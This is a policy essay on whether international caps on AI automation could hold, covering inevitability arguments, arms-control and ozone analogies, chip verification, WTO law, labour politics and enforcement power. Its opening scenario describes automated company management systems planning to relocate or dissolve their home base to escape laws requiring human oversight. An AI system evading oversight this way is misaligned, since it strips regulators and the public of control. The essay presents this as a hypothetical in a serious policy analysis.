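Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, extend Critch and Russell's story of the production web to include governments' responses. In their version, several governments notice that automated companies control most manufacturing, and pass laws that require human oversight of major business decisions. The companies' management systems respond by planning to move abroad or to reorganise as networks with no home country. Other states offer them tax breaks, because these companies bring in revenue without needing schools or hospitals. The countries that regulate lose jobs and tax revenue, and voters blame the politicians.

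In one scenario, world leaders sign several agreements to limit automation. The agreements fail because any country that cheats gains a decisive economic advantage, while the economies of countries that comply shrink. Hardly anyone revolts, because houses and food have become cheaper and shutting down the machines would cause immediate collapse.

This is a story, so it can't show that agreements would fail. Its governments never inspect one another or close their markets to a country that cheats. But it does raise a problem that the two-country game leaves out. When 190 states have to keep a cap, a single small state can host automated companies and profit from them without an army or a large population. Grey and Segerie also point out that a government may sign an agreement and continue in secret through classified programmes or private companies, and that the next government may abandon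 the agreement.

### The case that full automation is inevitable

Barnett and colleagues go further and argue that no limit could hold for long. They compare humanity to a stream that flows into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but these only delay its arrival. Their argument has five steps:

1. Inventions appear soon after they become possible, whoever makes them.
2. Societies with similar problems arrive at similar technologies, even without any contact.
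3. Governments cannot permanently keep people from a technology that offers quick, overwhelming advantages and has no good substitute.
4. Full automation is such a technology.
5. Somebody will therefore automate everything, and the only choice is whether to hurry it along.

For the first premise, they cite inventions that people made independently at almost the same time. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both found the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886. In 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone on the same day that Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for a nearly identical design. They also estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

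These cases show that a country can't prevent an invention just by declining to make it. They are weaker evidence about a cap, which limits how much people use a machine that already exists. They are also a biased sample, because a list of inventions leaves out everything that people could have invented and didn't.

The evidence for the second premise is that Spain and the Aztec empire both had irrigation, cities on a grid, currency, tax officials and standing armies when they met in 1519, after developing separately for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues conclude that problems often have only one efficient solution.

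The third premise matters most for a cap. Catholic monarchs tried to control the printing press but failed to stop Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. Barnett and colleagues accept that governments have held back nuclear power, but attribute this to the availability of coal, oil and gas. They see no such substitute for AI that can do any job, so they think a country that refused it would quickly fall behind.

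### Replies to the inevitability argument

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago names the view of Barnett and colleagues after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before birth who will be saved. He argues that if nobody can change the course of technology, the people who speed it up can regard themselves as blameless. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to work for individual users, so he has a commercial interest in the dispute, as Barnett and colleagues do.

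Drago's best counterexample to the second premise is the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues list among the inventions that civilisations all made separately. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable animals, but Drago replies that people could have pushed carts, and that the Incas had llamas and used them as pack animals. The ancient Greeks built a geared machine for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the 14th century.

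Barnett and colleagues could answer that wheels reached Mexico in the end. Drago considers this unfalsifiable, since any technology that people have not adopted may still arrive later. But the history of the wheel also gives supporters of a cap reason for concern. The Aztecs could do without carts partly because none of their neighbours had any. Countries would all be in that position if every one of them kept to the cap, but not if one strong country stayed outside it.

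Drago makes the same complaint about the third premise. If governments manage to restrain a technology, Barnett and colleagues can always say that its advantages were not overwhelming. The complaint is fair when someone judges the advantages only afterwards. It is weaker for AI, because Barnett and colleagues have said in advance that its advantages will be overwhelming. A cap that lasted for decades would prove them wrong.

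Governments can also steer technology by paying for a better alternative. Solar and wind power once cost far more than coal, but subsidies supported them until they could compete. Drago hopes that AI that assists people could follow the same path. It has more potential customers than AI that replaces people, so it could improve faster. AI agents were still unreliable when he wrote this, but they now finish tasks that take a person a week, so assistive AI has less of a head start than he thought. He also admits that the market for assistive AI will shrink if many people lose their wages first.

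The fourth premise is harder to assess. A country that automated nothing would surely fall behind, but a cap might leave only a few per cent of tasks to people. By Jones and Tonetti's estimates, a country that broke such a cap might gain almost nothing for decades if AI advances slowly, or an enormous amount if it advances fast.

Historians have a broader objection. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that people who disagree about the future of AI mostly disagree about the history and philosophy of technological change rather than the machines. It also argues that those who say AI will inevitably transform society have a heavy burden of proof, and that this belief itself creates pressure to get there first. In the game, once both countries fear a catastrophe, each keeps the cap if it expects the other to. A government that believes full automation is inevitable will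 expect the other country to break the cap, so it will automate too and help to make full automation inevitable.

Someone who believes automation is inevitable can still reject the advice to hurry. The essay *Water Above the Ocean* argues that technology largely shapes society, but that even expected outcomes can be delayed for a long time. Water runs downhill, yet plenty of it sits in lakes and glaciers high above the valley, some for more than a million years. The essay also argues that how an inevitable change happens matters. It considers the end of the British Empire inevitable, but notes that Canada became independent slowly and peacefully, while hundreds of thousands of people died when India did. It accepts that delay can also do harm, and predicts that resistance to self-driving cars will cause many deaths. Its reasoning supports limiting the pace of automation better than it supports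 a permanent cap.

### Cloning, bombs, codes and refrigerants

Past attempts at restraint differ in how much a cheat stood to gain and in how easily others could catch it.

| Technology | What a cheat gains | How visible cheating is | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Little, and only after decades | Low | No confirmed case |
| Nuclear weapons | Great military power | Fairly high | Nine states have them |
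| Strong encryption | Privacy and sales | Very low | Controls collapsed |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Slightly cheaper products | High, because the air carries traces | Nearly complete phase-out |

Barnett and colleagues call cloning an apparent counterexample to their view, but note that a cloned child would take decades to bring a country any advantage. They are probably right that the delay makes restraint easy. Bourgon draws a different lesson from a related case, altering the genes that children inherit. He says tens of thousands of people could do this alone, but almost nobody does because scientists who try it lose their funding and their colleagues. A taboo can therefore prevent work that inspectors could not stop. But firms already automate openly and investors reward them for it, so a taboo against automation would have to overcome a practice that most people consider respectable.

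Nuclear weapons fit the third premise less well than Barnett and colleagues suggest. Several countries built them despite international efforts, which counts against a complete ban. The record on limiting them is much better. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, and South Africa later built six bombs and dismantled them. The United States and Russia, though rivals, also kept for years to a treaty that capped each at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. The treaty weakened when Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and it expired in February 2026.

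Fear helped make such agreements possible. According to Bourgon, President Reagan was depressed for two weeks after watching *The Day After*, a television film about the aftermath of a nuclear attack. Bourgon gives the film much of the credit for Reagan's talks with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. One film can hardly explain so much, but both leaders did come to see their own arsenals as part of the danger.

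Encryption is the most discouraging case. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have let officials read coded messages. Barnett and colleagues say the effort collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. AI models that anyone can download spread the same way. But the encryption controls were mainly one government's policy, as was Britain's ban on exporting machines. Such failures show that a country can't contain a useful technology alone, which is why supporters of a cap want it to be international.

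The agreement on ozone, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, worked best and now includes every member of the United Nations. Grey and Segerie attribute its success to clear scientific agreement, the existence of alternative chemicals, and technology and money for developing countries. The protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. In 2018, scientists found from air samples that emissions of one banned gas had risen unexpectedly. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, where emissions soon fell again.

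A cap on automation lacks most of these advantages. Economists disagree about the harm, automation leaves no trace in the air, and a state that cheated could gain far more than cheaper refrigerators. Grey and Segerie add that AI develops faster and involves more kinds of actors. Automation therefore most resembles nuclear weapons in what a state might gain by cheating, and encryption in how easily it spreads.

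### What inspectors could check

Hardware is the part of the AI industry that inspectors could check most easily. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how two hostile governments could verify a limit on large training runs. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Later, servers around the world could check a chip's location by sending it signals, because the delay in the reply limits how far away the chip can be. This fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and uses it to reply from elsewhere.

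Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory rather than search for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips, while a country could hide a data centre or spread a training run over several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each. For declared sites, they describe a system in which the owner records what each chip did and inspectors rerun a sample of the work. The owner must show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. Most of these methods need years of further research, and rerunning the work requires a computer that both sides trust.

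People are another source of information. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work for many kinds of agreement, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines checks on chips and data centres with checks that depend on staff. A programme with thousands of employees is hard to keep secret, though it is much easier in a country that jails people for talking to foreigners.

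Companies that provide models could report how customers use them, as Anthropic already does in its Economic Index. Auditors could also visit a small random sample of ordinary firms. If 5% of a country's firms secretly broke the cap, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. To recognise a violation, the auditors would still have to tell a real human decision from nominal approval. A government that wanted to cheat could also concentrate its automation in the army or in state companies that foreign auditors may not enter.

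### Why ordinary use is harder to see than training

A large training run needs many chips that work together for months. About 5,800 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed would take 100 days to repeat GPT-4's training. With cooling, they would draw roughly eight megawatts, enough for a power company to notice. Once the model exists, a firm can run many models of similar ability on a single eight-chip server, which uses about ten kilowatts and fits in a cupboard. If 700 firms each had such a server, they would use nearly as many chips as the training run, but no single site would stand out.

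Scher and Thiergart say it is hard to monitor how a model is used because inspectors would have to know about every copy. Their most promising idea is to keep the model inside a secure data centre and watch the centre closely. This cannot work for models already released for download, since nobody knows how many copies exist.

A cap on automation would have to limit ordinary use of AI, which some of the best tools for detecting training allow to continue. One such tool is to connect a group of 128 chips tightly to each other but only weakly to the outside, so that the group can send out text but cannot exchange the huge amounts of data needed to join a larger training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would use such restrictions so that people could keep using services like the existing ChatGPT.

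Even knowing what every chip computes would not be enough to tell whether a state was keeping to a cap. A model that summarises a medical report for a caseworker and a model that refuses the claim may do almost the same calculations. Whether the work counts as automation depends on how the office uses the output, which no measurement of electricity or data can show.

Bourgon suggests starting with an easier agreement, in which the United States and China would both agree not to publish models with dangerous abilities, such as finding weaknesses in computer systems. Each could check compliance by looking at what the other's companies release. If the rule covered all the strongest models, it would also mean that people could use them only through providers that inspectors can question. It would not affect models people already have.

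### Trade penalties and the WTO

Once inspectors find a violation, the most obvious way for other countries to punish it is to restrict trade. Suppose that breaking the cap raises a country's income by 10%, and that it sells exports worth 20% of its income to countries that keep the cap. A border charge of a quarter of the price would cost it only 5% of its income, even if its exporters bore the whole charge. The charge would have to be at least half the price to cancel the gain. If breaking the cap raised income by 30%, losing all of these export earnings would not cancel the gain.

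Refusing to sell advanced chips to the country might hurt more, because few companies make them. But this penalty is also weaker if the country has already stockpiled chips or learned to make its own. Any trade penalty would do less harm to an economy like the production web, which supplies most of its own needs.

Trade penalties may also break the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). A country that has opened a service sector must generally treat foreign suppliers no worse than domestic suppliers of "like" services, and it may not favour one WTO member over another. In *AI, Job Displacement, and the WTO* (2025), Tsai-fang Chen, a law professor in Taiwan, imagines a country that requires human agents in its call centres and lets AI only assist them. A foreign company that sells a fully automated service could complain of discrimination, since customers may get the same help from either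 service. Old promises to open a sector could also cover AI, because a WTO panel ruled in an online gambling dispute that such promises apply to every means of delivery unless otherwise specified.

The exceptions are uncertain. Countries may temporarily restrict imports of a particular product when they seriously injure an industry, but a thriving industry that has dismissed its workers may not count as injured, and no similar rule exists for services. Members may also take measures necessary to protect public morals. Chen wants them to declare that this covers protecting workers from machines. A ban on foreign software that sentences defendants would fit this exception fairly well. A charge on all automated insurance would look much more like ordinary protection of a domestic industry.

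Another obstacle to enforcing a cap with tariffs has recently disappeared. Since 1998, WTO members had agreed not to impose customs duties on digital transmissions, which would have ruled out a tariff on AI services delivered online. *WTO talks in Yaounde ends in failure with no significant deals* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that the agreement expired in March after Brazil blocked an extension over a separate dispute about agriculture. Countries may now impose such duties, but *India's digital trade dilemma deepens after WTO duty moratorium lapses* (Ambey, 2026) found little sign by July that they were doing so. By May, 60 of the 166 members had agreed among themselves to ban the duties permanently, according to *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (Mail & Guardian, 2026). Those 60 would have to withdraw from that agreement before they could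 use a digital tariff to enforce a cap.

The WTO's enforcement is weak. Its appeals body has not worked since 2019, because members could not agree on new judges. A country that loses a case can still appeal to this body, which cannot hear the appeal, and Mail & Guardian counts 25 cases that have ended this way. A country that punished another for breaking the cap, or that used the cap as a pretext for keeping out foreign competitors, might therefore face no consequences even if a panel ruled against it.

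Chen proposes a special safeguard that would cover goods and services together and count job losses as sufficient injury. This would give a cap a firmer legal basis. But the WTO is unlikely to adopt such a reform soon, because its members normally decide by consensus, and a dispute about farming can be enough to end a 28-year-old agreement.

### Whether labour unrest could supply the support

A cap also needs governments that want to enforce it year after year. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that angry workers could supply the pressure. They want a long-lasting ban on advanced AI research to protect humanity from extinction. Three other philosophers had hoped that serious AI accidents would frighten the public into supporting one. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that a company can describe an accident as a glitch it has fixed, but cannot explain away mass unemployment.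 Job losses would also bring in unions and small businesses that take little interest in AI safety, and labour movements may be better at organising across borders than a small group of experts.

The strategy depends on automation spreading quickly. If it spreads slowly, new jobs appear, governments make small concessions, and people who lose their jobs blame themselves. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore consider the implication that supporters of a ban should for a time oppose policies that slow automation or soften its effects, such as a basic income. They admit that this is ethically dubious, and that mass unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power, make war more likely, and leave more skilled people willing to commit atrocities. The plan might also have to stay secret, because workers would be unlikely to trust allies who had helped put them out of work.

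If workers wait until machines have replaced many of them before pressing for a cap to preserve people's influence, they will be angrier but less able to force anyone to listen. The sudden shock that this strategy depends on has also not yet come, since US employers blamed AI for only a small share of the job cuts they announced in 2025.

Workers might also demand something other than a treaty. A union whose members have lost work to a foreign company's software may prefer a tariff, which helps them this year, to a cap that also binds their own employers. Chinese law allows only one trade union federation, under the Communist Party, so pressure there would have to come mainly from officials' fear of disorder. Trivium China's *Policy discourse signals growing worry about AI and jobs* (2026) describes one sign of concern, an article by a Chinese law scholar who called in April for legislation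 to prevent mass unemployment from AI. Agreeing to a cap that foreign inspectors would check would be a much larger step.

### A lower ceiling for poorer countries

The countries that automated first became rich partly by doing so, and a cap could prevent others from following them. A cap that held every country at its present level would keep a country that is 20% automated far behind one that is 60% automated. A common ceiling of 60% would leave the poorer country room to grow, but it would stop both from using future AI, which the poorer one may need more. For example, a rule that only doctors may diagnose patients means longer waits in a country with one doctor for every 300 people, but it may leave patients with no diagnosis in a country with one for every 10,000.

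A cap could also help poorer countries by restraining rich ones. Workers in poorer countries can lose jobs to machines abroad, even though their own economies appear less exposed to AI. Chen cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% worldwide. But if a company in Germany can automate its customer service, it has less reason to pay for a call centre in the Philippines. Chen compares this to the collapse of India's textile industry during Britain's industrial revolution.

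An agreement could exempt poorer countries or give them longer to comply, as the Montreal Protocol did, but automated companies would then move to wherever the cap did not apply. The agreement could deny the exemption to foreign-owned factories or limit their exports, but poorer countries would then lose much of the investment they wanted. Citizens of exempt countries would also lack whatever protection the cap gives against a government that no longer needs them.

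Rich countries could instead pay poorer ones to accept the cap. Chen proposes an "AI Adjustment Fund" to finance training and social protection, but its purpose would be to help countries adjust to AI, not to compensate them for forgoing it. Full compensation could be very expensive. If, for example, the cap cut growth from 5% to 3% a year in a country of 50 million people with an income of €5,000 per person, each person would have about €9,000 a year after 20 years instead of €13,300. Making up the difference would take more than €210 billion in that year alone, which is more than all rich countries together gave in official aid in 2024. A later government in a rich country could also stop paying, and the poorer country would still lack the factories it would otherwise have built.

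### The power of the enforcer

A body that could enforce a cap everywhere would know where the world's chips are and could enter businesses and perhaps switch off their machines. Whoever controlled that body could spy on rivals, ruin a country's economy or exempt their friends. The danger would be greatest if the body kept powerful AI for its inspections while denying it to everyone else.

Bourgon acknowledges that some people expect an AI agreement to lead to an international police state, and says he would not want to live in one. He thinks inspectors could concentrate on large training runs, while shared fear and social disapproval deter the rest, as with the genetic alteration of children. This is a reasonable answer for an input cap, which requires close inspection of perhaps a few hundred sites. An overall cap would need information from ordinary offices, shops and farms, where social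 disapproval would be a weak deterrent because few people object to, for example, a farmer buying a robot.

A treaty could divide the powers, for example by having an agency inspect, a court judge, and the member states impose penalties. For the most dangerous power, switching off chips, it could require the consent of several independent authorities. Suppose there are three, and each has a 10% chance of falling under the control of someone who would misuse its vote. If all three must agree, the chance of a wrongful shutdown is 0.1%, but the chance that at least one blocks a justified shutdown is 27%. If two are enough, both risks are about 3%. The calculation assumes that the three fail independently, which is doubtful if the same great power appoints or pressures them all.

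The WTO's members disabled its appeals body just by failing to appoint judges, which shows how easily dividing a body's powers can leave it unable to act. But a body that can act despite such obstruction is harder to stop when it does wrong. Countries could protect themselves with a right to leave, like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. But North Korea announced its withdrawal from that treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later.
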